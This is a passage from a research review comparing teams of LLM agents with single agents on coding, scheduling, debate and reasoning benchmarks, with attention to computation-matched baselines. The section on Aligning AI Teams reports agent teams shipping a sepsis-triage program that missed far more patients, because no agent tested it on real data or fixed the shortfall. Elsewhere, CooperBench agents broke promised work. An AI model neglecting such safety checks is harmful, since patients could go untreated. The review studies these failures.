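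Messages reduced the number of conflicting edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. In one failed task, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed which values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. In 42%, one agent had clearly announced its plans and the other acted as though that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered.

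On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, some of this fall would have happened anyway, because more features had to work. But success fell faster than it would have if each feature had independently worked 83% of the time, which would give 69% for two features, 57% for three and 47% for four.

These agents worked under harsher conditions than most teams need to face. A shared workspace, or a final agent that tested and repaired the merged program, might have prevented many of the failures. CooperBench therefore tests how well agents coordinate by message alone, and its results don't necessarily show the best that two coding agents can do.

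### One agent for each user

Agents may also work for different people who want different things. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent serving every user (a coordinator) with a team of separate agents, one for each user. They chose requests that a current model could handle individually, so that failures would come from coordination.

They built 77 scenarios in four settings. Researchers share an overnight budget for running AI jobs, programmers share a queue for getting changes into a software release, patients compete for appointments at a full clinic, and friends or colleagues place a group order or booking. The first three settings gave these results, as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

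| Setting | Claude Opus 5: coordinator, team | Claude Sonnet 5: coordinator, team |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64%, 30% | 32%, 12% |
| Release queue | 92%, 81% | 93%, 78% |
| Clinic | 84%, 71% | 74%, 65% |

In the fourth setting, one user makes a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators honoured it about twice as often as teams did.

The causes differed. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In group orders, the special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often only as a message it hadn't read. The team honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in the ordering agent's context, and 19% to 36% of the time when it wasn't.

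Each setting also needed its own fix. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent told to complete the most valuable work, and teams of four and eight then outperformed the coordinator. In the release queue, a lead and a clear order of priority raised both models to 97%, though Opus 5 teams did about as well with the order alone. In the clinic, firmer instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from other callers raised Opus 5 from 71% to 95%, above its coordinator's 84%. Only the teams received the extra instructions, which might also have helped a coordinator.

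When the researchers reran group orders that had failed, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 45.5% of the time with nothing changed, which is another example of how much a second attempt can recover by chance. Allowing only a lead agent to place the order made little difference, with a rate of 47.4%. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the rate to 73.1%.

### Work that no agent checks

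A team can also do worse in ways that its main score doesn't measure. In Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), *Aligning AI Teams*, a manager and eight programmers, all copies of one Anthropic model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept costs down, but it couldn't do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for a single agent's. A benchmark that only checked whether each programmer's part worked could have missed this difference.

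Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice the missed patients and try to fix the problem. In a statistical analysis across models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between the two. Yet on a second task, recommending news articles, the same model's team was only 3 points less safe than its single agent, the smallest gap of the five models tested. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

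### Shared and divided information

Paliskara and colleagues ran the clinic experiment in two versions, which directly tests whether dividing information causes the trouble. In one, each urgent patient gives all the relevant facts in a single call. In the other, the facts arrive over two to five calls, which different agents may take.

| Model | Facts together: coordinator, team | Gap | Facts scattered: coordinator, team | Gap |
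|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8%, 92.8% | 4.0 | 92.6%, 56.9% | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9%, 89.6% | 0.3 | 70.2%, 44.9% | 25.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7%, 85.2% | 3.5 | 59.6%, 44.8% | 14.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3%, 71.1% | 12.2 | 84.6%, 70.2% | 14.4 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1%, 82.5% | 9.6 | 76.3%, 67.9% | 8.4 |

For three of the five models, scattering the facts turned a small gap into a large one. GPT-5.6-sol was the best coordinator in both versions, but its team came only third when the facts were scattered. Opus 5's team, by contrast, did about equally badly in both versions. For 80% of the patients it missed in the scattered version, some agent had all the facts by the end. Opus 5 agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

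This distinction resolves much of the apparent conflict with the first view. The classifier that predicted team results well from solo correctness did so for teams of copies that all received the same complete question. In Davidson and colleagues' study, each agent had half a map. The agents in Khatua and colleagues' study couldn't see each other's code, and those in Paliskara and colleagues' study served different users. A model's solo answer can predict the team's result well in the first situation and poorly in the others.

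Splitting up work doesn't always make agents dependent on each other. When Anthropic set agents to search software for security flaws, a flaw that one agent missed didn't undermine another's work. In the core parts of the software, agents that coordinated used about as many tokens per flaw found as agents that worked independently.

The two views do conflict if the first is also meant to cover divided work. It would then imply that two agents with half a map each should do about as well as one agent with the whole map, but nearly every model in the maze study did worse in pairs. Solo correctness may still set a rough upper limit in such cases. Suppose a single agent completes half of the programming tasks, and a pair completes half of those and no others. The solo and paired results then agree on 75% of tasks, but a solo success gives the pair only an even chance, whereas a solo failure means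 the pair is certain to fail.

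## Is the gain from coordination or from extra computation?

A team calls its model many times, so a team that beats a single call may have gained only from the extra calls. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives an example from tests of debate by Choi, Zhu and Li. Across 14 pairs of a model and a benchmark, one run averaged 67.0%, a debate among five copies averaged 71.5%, and a majority vote on the answers those copies gave before reading each other's averaged 74.7%. The debate beat the single run by 4.5 points, but it took more computation than the vote and lowered the score by about three points.

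### Three rivals

Researchers need to compare a team with at least three solo baselines. The first is a single pass, which uses the least computation. If a team beats it, the gain may come from coordination, extra computation or both. The second is self-consistency, which takes a vote among several solo answers. It repeats the attempt, as a team does, but without any messages. The third is one agent that reasons for longer. Voting finds the answer that a model gives most often, whereas longer reasoning can change which answer that is, so a team may beat voting and lose to longer reasoning, or the reverse.

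In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, Llama 3.1 8B answered 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. A single pass scored 40.8%, and five copies that debated for three rounds scored 56.7%. A vote among 16 solo answers scored about 58% and used fewer tokens than debate (13,982 against 19,571). The 95% interval for debate's score minus voting's runs from −6.5 to +3.5 points, so a small advantage for debate remains possible. The experiment could not test whether a single copy that thinks for longer would match debate, because this model has no thinking mode and wrote slightly less when told to think more.

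The conclusion also depends on what researchers hold equal. Suppose three agents debate for two rounds, with a 400-token prompt and 100-token answers. The first round uses 3 × 500 = 1,500 tokens. In the second, each agent also reads the other two answers, so the round uses 3 × 700 = 2,100. The total of 3,600 tokens is enough for 7.2 solo answers. For a fair comparison, researchers should therefore take a vote among three solo answers if they hold the number of agents equal, six if they hold calls equal, and about seven if they hold tokens equal. Holding time equal changes the comparison again, because the agents write simultaneously and one agent writing as much as the whole team would take about three times as long.

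In general, a debate among K agents over T rounds uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

solo answers, where r is the share of a solo call's tokens that the model writes itself. This assumes that each agent reads only the previous round's answers. For the five-agent debate on MMLU-Pro, the figure was about 22, so a vote among five answers would have been far too cheap to count as an equal rival.

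A comparison in which the team and a rival use unequal amounts of a resource can still be conclusive in one direction. If the rival does at least as well while using no more of the resource, the comparison shows no net benefit from coordination. If the team does better, its lead counts as a gain over that rival only if the rival had at least as much of the resource available.

### Nine studies pooled

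To check published results, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted 516 team configurations from the tables of nine studies and sorted the comparisons by the single agent's resources. A difference of −0.01 means the team scored one percentage point lower than the single agent.

| Rival | Comparisons | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 358 | −0.032 |
| Several solo samples, usually with a vote | 360 | −0.051 |
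| Single agent with the same limit on thinking tokens or steps | 114 | −0.012 |

These averages come from different studies, so comparing them doesn't show how teams fare as the single-model baseline gets harder to beat. Teams did worse on average than even one pass, so here there was no average advantage for extra computation to explain. That result is largely due to one study, by Zhang and colleagues, which supplies 180 of the 358 comparisons with one pass. Without it, the mean of those comparisons would be about −0.005, and the mean against solo samples would move from −0.051 to about −0.038. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) supplies 96 of the 114 comparisons in the last row. The other 18 come from Kim and colleagues' coding tests, with only 20 tasks each.

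Comparing the same teams with both one pass and several solo samples is more informative, and five of the studies allow it. Of 123 team results that beat one pass, 53 failed to beat the solo samples. Only 15 of those 53 had a statistically significant lead over one pass. On average, a team's lead was 3.6 points smaller over the solo samples than over one pass. The team's score cancels out in the subtraction, so this difference measures only how much several samples improve on one pass. A team's lead over one pass has to be larger than that before it suggests anything about coordination.

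The pooled average is also a poor guide to any particular team, because about 93% of the variation among the results reflects real differences between comparisons rather than sampling noise. Across all comparisons against the two stricter kinds of rival, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi estimated that a team would score about 55% where a single agent scored 60%, but a new study could plausibly find a team score anywhere from 47% to 63%. Of these 474 comparisons, 171 significantly favoured the single agent and 35 the team. Chance alone would produce about 12 significant results in each direction, so some of the teams' gains are probably real, although many comparisons share a baseline and so are not independent.

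One exception is a study by Wunderlich and colleagues, in which debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro with similar computation. A system in which models read and combine several drafts beat self-consistency by 2.7 points. Another exception is GPT-5's large gain from the expert-designed finance team, but fixed code did part of that team's work, and the single agent had no such code. The nine studies are also not a representative sample, because six are sceptical audits and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five without a systematic search.

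### What more votes cannot fix

Copies of one model share its mistakes. Since voting lowers accuracy on questions that the model usually gets wrong, even an unlimited number of votes can add only so much. Imagine a test of two-answer questions on which a model has a 90% chance of success on half, a 60% chance on a fifth and a 20% chance on the remaining three-tenths. Even if the copies answer independently, a vote gives these results:

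| Answers in the vote | Questions at 90% | Questions at 60% | Questions at 20% | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 20% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 64.8% | 10.4% | 64.7% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 68.3% | 5.8% | 65.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Adding more voting copies can't raise the score above the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct, which is 70% here. To score higher, a system has to change how likely each answer is, for example through longer thinking, new information or a reliable check.

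A common way to express the limit is an effective team size. If K answers have equal variance and each pair has correlation ρ, their average varies as much as the average of

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent answers. At a correlation of 0.5, five agents count as 1.67 and no number of agents counts as more than two. In the example above, the correlation is about 0.4, so five copies count as roughly two. This correlation comes entirely from differences between questions, because the copies' answers to any one question are independent.

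Agents that read each other's answers may also copy mistakes. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's MMLU-Pro experiment, five copies of a model agreed on a wrong answer on 2.4% of questions when they answered independently and on 16.4% after debate. A developer who treated unanimity as a sign of reliability would have been misled more often after debate.

### Can a message add information?

Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that the single agent can read, and M a message that one team member writes from C for another. Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The data processing inequality states that

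I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

so a summary can't hold more information about the answer than its source. If a planner reads a long contract and leaves a clause out of its summary, the next agent can't recover the clause from the summary.

The lowest error rate achievable from C also can't be higher than the lowest achievable from M, because an agent that has C could write the message itself and then do whatever the second agent would have done with it.

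This result applies to the best possible reader, so it assumes that the lone agent uses its whole context well. A real model may overlook the clause in the full contract but notice it in a summary, a loss that Anchan and Sen call the attention tax. A model can also fail when it has all the information it needs. The statement of a mathematics problem already determines the answer, but the model may not work out what follows from it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also points out that the inequality doesn't determine whether voting or debate works better when both use the same number of tokens.

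Tran and Kiela tested the assumption by damaging the text given to Qwen3-30B. The single agent stayed ahead of a sequential team when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the team was clearly ahead at 70%. The team also led when they masked 70% of the tokens. Both systems worked from damaged text, so the team presumably made better use of what was left. But the single agent kept a small lead when the researchers deleted 70% of the tokens, and it stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences. Text with irrelevant sentences is much closer to ordinary long documents than text in which most words are random.

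The inequality also doesn't apply when each agent has facts that the others lack. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built a task in which each of five agents saw only part of the evidence about four candidates, and the evidence they all shared favoured a wrong one. Debate scored 18.2%, while a vote among 30 answers based on such partial views scored 1.0% for about the same number of tokens. Random guessing would score 25%, though, and a debate in which the messages came from unrelated questions scored 24.8%, so the gain over voting may have come from messages that unsettled the agents' first choice without conveying the missing evidence. One agent with all the evidence scored 92.5% in a single pass, so most of the difficulty came from dividing the evidence.

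### Equal thinking budgets

In Tran and Kiela's main experiment, single agents and five kinds of team had the same limit on thinking tokens. Prompts and final answers did not count toward the limit. The questions, from the FRAMES and MuSiQue benchmarks, required several facts in a chain, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. The table averages the results for Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

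| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Independent agents plus a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, neither kind of system has room for useful reasoning, so we can learn little from the teams' lead there. From 500 tokens up, the single agent has the highest average. Its lead over debate falls from 3 points at 1,000 tokens to less than 1 point at 10,000.

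The multi-agent systems caught up partly by using more thinking tokens. Single agents often stopped well below the token limit. With Qwen3-30B on FRAMES and a limit of 10,000, the single agent used an average of 1,307 thinking tokens and scored 26.3%, debate used 4,061 and scored 24.0%, and the independent agents used 5,571 and scored 26.3%. At the higher limits, the experiment therefore compares systems that had the same token limit but used different amounts.

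Debate beat the single agent in one setting, scoring 47.0% against 41.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a limit of 5,000 tokens. Tran and Kiela then prompted the single agent to list ambiguities in the question and weigh different interpretations before answering. Its score rose to 45.5%, closing 3.6 points of the 5.1-point gap without adding an agent.

In the paper's error analysis, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, the sequential team correctly answered 72 of the 786 questions that the single agent got wrong (9%), but it missed 124 of the 389 that the single agent got right (32%). The team's reasoning mentioned about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent's. This wider search sometimes found an answer that the single agent had missed, but it also led the team to wrong answers where the single agent had been right. In 23 of these 124 cases, the right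 answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final response.

Tran and Kiela also found that token budgets are hard to enforce on commercial models. Google treats Gemini's thinking budget as a guide rather than a strict limit. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 10,000 tokens, the service reported 1,687 thinking tokens for a single agent, but the visible reasoning was only about 359 tokens. The reported count may include reasoning that the service doesn't show. A single agent's visible reasoning stopped growing at about 350 tokens, but a team produced more because it made several calls. Two systems with the same requested budget may therefore have used quite different amounts of computation.

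The other possible artefact is the wording of the questions. When Gemini rewrote the MuSiQue questions thoroughly, the single agent's score with Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 33.1% to 35.8%. The rewritten questions may have been clearer. Tran and Kiela instead take the rise as a sign that the models had memorised the originals, but memorisation should have made the originals easier. With Qwen3-30B, the single agent scored higher than the sequential team on every version of the questions.

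### Equal calls, and one agent in every role

A planner or critic could contribute more on multi-step tasks. *At Equal Inference Cost* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Every agent was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B. An automatic search improved the agents' instructions and was allowed roughly the same number of model calls for the team as for the single agent.

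On 134 new tasks, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks (p = 0.80). The team used 32.2 calls per task and the single agent 18.0, so despite the title, the two systems used equal computation only during the search. In a second version, the team's search had two to three times as much computation, and both systems scored 73.9%. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the team scored 0.185 out of 1 and the single agent 0.245, though this difference could be due to chance.

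A null result on 134 tasks does not rule out a moderate effect. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed, and the single agent solved seven that the team failed, so the data are compatible with a range from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 7. The team was also a weak example of a multi-agent system. The search found no useful instructions for the planner or the critic, which both ran on their defaults, and the planner's advice changed the executor's action only 14% of the time. Dylan and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might make better use of separate roles.

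Another way to test whether separate agents help is to have one model carry out the whole workflow. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), one model performed all the steps of a same-model team in a single conversation. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips with tools, it matched the team's success rate at a lower cost, partly because it didn't have to reprocess the same text for each agent. If this result holds elsewhere, a workflow can be valuable even when dividing it among copies of one model adds nothing.

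### Published team designs under one set of rules

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, built the BenchAgent framework to run six published team designs with the same model (GPT-4.1), tools and scoring. They tested each design and a single agent three times on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks. Only EvoAgent beat the single agent overall, scoring 79.7% against 76.7%. The other five designs scored 1.7 to 8.8 points below the single agent.

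Computation was only loosely matched, because every run of an agent had the same step limit but a team could start as many runs as its design required. EvoAgent used 1.27 times as many tokens as the single agent, and ChatEval used 4.34 times as many. The study also didn't compare the teams with a vote among solo answers, so EvoAgent's lead doesn't show that coordination helped. About two-thirds of that lead came from one reasoning benchmark, BBH, where EvoAgent scored 16 points higher than the single agent while using fewer tokens. Its lead on the other nine benchmarks averaged only about one point.

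The ranking changed on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve web searches and files. A team called Jarvis scored 46.7%, compared with 37.6% for the single agent, and used 28% fewer tokens. Extra tokens can't explain its lead, although each system ran only once. When Qwen3-32B replaced GPT-4.1, the single agent beat all six teams.

In a separate comparison, Anthropic's Claude Code, also running on GPT-4.1, created agents as it worked on each GAIA task. It scored 66.7% and used about 53,000 tokens per task, while the single agent used about 460,000. That difference is far larger than any among the six teams, but Claude Code also ran under different execution limits and handled context differently. The right comparison would have been with a single agent inside Claude Code, which Fu and colleagues don't report.

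Some complicated multi-agent designs are in effect votes among repeated answers. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined six frameworks that design or assemble teams automatically. In one, agents running on GPT-5 agreed unanimously at once in more than 90% of cases. In another, half of the 14 final designs ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers. A plain vote among five solo answers usually scored higher than the frameworks, often for less than a tenth of the cost. The frameworks did gain on very hard mathematics with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study favours the single agent in one respect, because the score it reports for that agent is the best of several.

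### More agents or more effort

Users can set how much effort current models put into reasoning, so longer thinking is a practical alternative to a team. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares the two on 50 web applications that agents had to build from a written specification. A lead agent could give parts of the job to up to five others at once. The score is the average share of an application's tests that passed.

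| Model and effort | Single agent: score, cost, time | Team: score, cost, time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6%, $1.22, 12 min | 84.9%, $3.07, 12 min |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0%, $4.82, 38 min | 90.4%, $8.54, 28 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5%, $4.08, 20 min | 91.2%, $9.10, 27 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8%, $23.77, 75 min | 93.2%, $122, 174 min |

Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents with the same model and effort. Only the 7.3-point gain for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort was statistically significant (p = 0.005), and it would remain significant after correcting for four comparisons. But each set-up was run only once, and the interval for Opus's 3.4-point gain at maximum effort is −1.4 to +8.3, so a worthwhile benefit there is still possible.

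Even the significant gain looks smaller at equal cost. GPT 6 Sol's medium-effort team cost more than its medium-effort single agent but less than its maximum-effort one. Linear interpolation between the two single agents gives a score of about 83.5% at the team's price of $3.07, which would reduce the team's lead from seven points to between one and two. Vals AI didn't test a single agent at that price, and if the first increases in effort help most, one might match or beat the team.

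The team may still be preferable when time matters, since it finished in 12 minutes while the maximum-effort single agent took 38. With Opus, teams were slower at both levels because the lead agent delegated the work in successive waves. Most of the extra cost came from agents rereading their context. At maximum effort, the agents in the Opus-led team read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

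More thinking didn't always help either. Opus cost nearly six times as much at maximum effort as at medium effort, but didn't score significantly better. A developer who is free to change models could also replace a team with a single Opus agent at medium effort, which scored about as well as GPT 6 Sol's maximum-effort team for less than half the price.

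## Do more communication and more rounds change the result?

Zhao and colleagues gave their teams two rounds of communication in the main study, then tested five rounds using Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on MATH500 and AIME 2025. Most architectures, including debate and hybrid, lost accuracy with the extra rounds, especially with the smaller model, and only centralised teams gained consistently. The extra rounds also used more tokens.

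One possible reason is how much the agents have to read. In a three-agent debate, each agent reads every answer given so far, so the last one to write in round five reads 14 answers. In a centralised team, the orchestrator reads only the three workers' latest answers, and each worker reads only the orchestrator's latest answer. But hybrid teams also did worse with more rounds, even though their workers never read more than six answers. Unlike agents in debates and workers in hybrid teams, centralised workers never read each other's work, which may stop a mistake from spreading before the orchestrator sees it.

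Token entropy dropped sharply between the first and second rounds, then barely changed through the fifth. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the first round largely decides the outcome. The flat entropy is weak evidence for this, because accuracy changed after round two in most architectures. First-round entropy also remained one of the best predictors of success in the five-round runs, but question difficulty could again explain the correlation.

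### Before and after the exchange

Zhao and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of giving agents roles from the effect of letting them talk. They compared the entropy of a single agent, a team in its first round, and the same team in its second round. They paired each of the main study's 35,660 team runs with the single agent's run on the same question with the same model.

The difference in entropy between the single agent and the first round is meant to show the effect of role prompts before the agents communicate. It was statistically significant in 23 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but its direction varied. On MMLU, for example, entropy rose with the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model and fell with Qwen3-8B.

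Agents exchange messages even in the first round, according to the paper's definitions of the architectures. The solver in a sequential team reads the planner's plan, and the second debater reads the first debater's answer. The first round therefore combines the effects of roles and communication.

Between the first and second rounds, entropy fell in 89.5% of runs.

| Architecture | Runs in which entropy fell | Team's accuracy minus the single agent's |
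|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 96.8% | −0.4 points |
| Centralised | 93.4% | −1.8 points |
| Debate | 88.9% | −2.0 points |
| Sequential | 78.8% | −5.8 points |

The entropy column in this table compares two rounds of the same team, while the accuracy column compares the team with a single agent. The table therefore shows that agents became more certain between rounds, but not that they became less accurate, because the team may already have been that much less accurate than the single agent after round one.

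Entropy should also fall somewhat whenever a model rereads a worked solution, because the model can repeat or confirm that solution whether it is right or wrong. The single agent rereads its own first answer in its second round. If its entropy fell as much as the teams' did, communication would explain little of the teams' fall, but the three-way comparison doesn't include that control.

### What counts as "possible anchoring"

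Zhao and colleagues found that entropy fell and accuracy rose in 6.2% of runs, which they label "genuine improvement". In 83.4% of runs, entropy fell but accuracy did not rise. They label these "possible anchoring", meaning the agents may have stuck too closely to an early answer. They take the contrast as evidence that interaction rarely corrects reasoning.

The second label, "possible anchoring", includes answers that were right and stayed right, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They don't report how many, but the earlier estimate that 53% to 66% of all runs ended with a right answer gives a range. Teams were slightly less accurate than single agents, so the range for team runs alone is about half a point lower. Subtracting the 6.2% that improved leaves at most 60% of runs in which entropy fell and a right answer stayed right. The low end is 36%, which assumes that the 10.5% of runs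 in which entropy didn't fall all ended with right answers. So in between 43% and 72% of the "possible anchoring" cases, the team kept a right answer and had nothing to improve.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. "Genuine improvement" occurred in 10.1% of runs with the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 2.9% of runs with Qwen3-8B. But a weaker model has more wrong answers to correct, so the rescue rate would be a fairer measure.

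### Debate as a fair game

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give a theoretical argument that further rounds of debate shouldn't help on average. They model a debate as a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game.

In this model, each agent holds a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

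Suppose five identical agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one. Each has a 60% chance of being right, so on average three answer correctly and two don't. Adding those answers to each agent's weights makes them 6 and 4, so the chance of being right is still 60%. If all five happen to be right, the chance rises to 80%, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 30%, but the average over all possible outcomes is still 60%.

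In general, let A be an agent's total weight, p its chance of being right, and N the number of answers it reads. Its weight on the right answer is pA, and it expects to read Np right answers. Its expected chance of being right in the next round is therefore

(pA + Np)/(A + N) = p.

This requires an agent to have the same average chance of being right as the agents it reads. That condition holds when identical agents all read each other. It can fail when agents are arranged in a line or a ring, because some agents see more right answers than others do.

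The theorem is about the average agent, so it doesn't imply that a vote taken after the debate is as accurate as one taken before. In the example, a majority vote among the five agents is right 68.3% of the time before debate, 66.7% after one round and 66.2% after two. Agents that have read the same answers are more likely to make the same mistake, so their votes are less independent. If each agent instead starts with a 40% chance of being right, the vote's accuracy rises slightly, from 31.7% to 33.3% and then 33.8%. In both cases, debate brings the vote's accuracy closer to that of a single agent.

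### Does real debate behave like this?

The tests by Choi and colleagues, in which a vote before debate beat the debate itself, also included longer debates. These are each model's average scores over seven benchmarks:

| Model | Single agent | Vote before debate | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

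Scores fell over the debate, which the model predicts for questions that agents usually get right. To test the theorem, Choi and colleagues tracked the agents' average accuracy and described it as essentially flat. With Qwen2.5-7B, it stayed at about 80% on medical questions through all five rounds. But on formal logic it fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%. That doesn't look like a fair game, in which accuracy would not be expected to change between rounds.

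The first exchange may have lowered accuracy more than any later one. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent scored 81.4%, but the average agent's accuracy is 54.0% at the start of the series, so the series seems to begin after the agents have read each other's answers once. On GSM8K, the single agent scored 87.1%, and the average at the start of the series is 77.4%. On the five multiple-choice benchmarks, the two figures differ by less than two points, so the theorem describes the first exchange well there.

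Arithmetic and GSM8K are the two benchmarks on which agents have to write out a number, so some of the loss could come from answers that the grading program failed to read. Choi and colleagues report that on GSM8K, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% with an earlier study's method of extracting answers. When they told agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%.

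### When agents can tell which answer is right

In the model, agents count answers without judging them. Real agents also read each other's reasoning, and a good argument may persuade them even if only one agent makes it. In the example with weights of 3 and 2, if each right answer added 1.5 to the weight instead of 1, the average agent's chance of being right would rise from 60% to 64.7% in one round.

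The martingale theorem assumes that agents only count answers. Several papers derive gains from debate by changing this assumption, so their results are compatible with the theorem. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a theorem by Hu and colleagues in which expected accuracy rises if at least one response closely fits the correct underlying idea. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), agents give more weight to confident answers, which helps if confident answers are more likely to be correct. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proposes training models so that their private criticism of the debate favours the truth.

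Choi and colleagues tested three such changes. In the first, an agent that gives the right answer has to keep it for the rest of the debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the average score after five rounds to 82.9%, but it requires the answer key, so it only shows how much there is to gain. The other two don't need the key. In one, agents kept an answer that matched the previous round's majority, which raised the score to 75.2%. In the other, agents switched to the majority answer 30% of the time, which raised it to 75.8%. Both scores are about five points better than ordinary debate but below the 76.9% from voting before the debate began.

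*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a direct reply from a different group. It found that debate had no gain over voting with Qwen2.5-3B, which is consistent with the martingale model, but a persistent gain with the newer Qwen3-4B. The main comparison was between four copies of Qwen3-4B debating for up to five rounds and a vote among 20 solo answers. Over eight test sets, debate averaged 74.8% and voting averaged 71.6%.

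Most of that gain comes from one test set. On 60 questions about morality, debate scored 50% and voting 30%, a difference of 12 questions. Over the other seven sets, debate led by an average of only 0.8 points, and voting won two of them. The reply shows that debate can beat voting, but gives little reason to expect a large gain on most subjects.

Its more useful contribution is a way to locate the gain. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues split the questions that the initial vote gets wrong into two groups, according to whether any agent had proposed the right answer. Let h be the share of all questions on which some agent was right but the vote was wrong, and let u be the share on which no agent was right. If v is the vote's accuracy, then

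gain over voting = h × (share of h recovered) + u × (share of u solved) − v × (share of v spoiled).

This is the rescue-and-loss calculation again, with the initial vote in place of the solo model. It explains why debate among near-identical copies leaves little room for improvement. If the copies all give the same wrong answer, h is zero, and the debate has to produce an answer that none of them had thought of. When some agent has the right answer, the others still have to recognise it. If three agents favour a wrong answer and two the right one, and the agents had no prior preference, the reasoning for the right answer must outweigh the wrong answer's one-vote lead.

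### Ability or the format of the debate?

Whether agents recognise a good argument may depend more on their ability than on the rules of debate. Wu, Li and Li (2025) tested this in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* with logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. The agents work out each character's role from the characters' statements. Each agent first proposes a full solution. The team then discusses one character at a time, and agents may revise their answers after each discussion.

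Accuracy rose from 17% to 69% on puzzles with four characters, and from 3% to 36% on those with eight. These gains are much larger than those in the other debate studies, but Wu and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of debate. Going through the characters one by one gives each agent a lot of extra reasoning, and they didn't test a single agent that went through the same steps alone. GPT-5 also broke ties in the final vote, although the default team consisted of smaller models.

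Wu and colleagues then used a regression on 745 debates to find what predicted final accuracy. The share of roles that agents had right before the debate was the strongest predictor. Teams also did better when the agents' first answers had no clear majority. A second pass through the characters, a different order of discussion and visible confidence scores had no statistically significant effect. The estimated gain from a second pass was 1.9 points, with a standard error of 1.5, so the true gain could still be four or five points.

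The regression also associated larger teams with better performance, but this is hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues enlarged the team from three agents to four by adding the strongest agent. Team size and ability therefore rose together.

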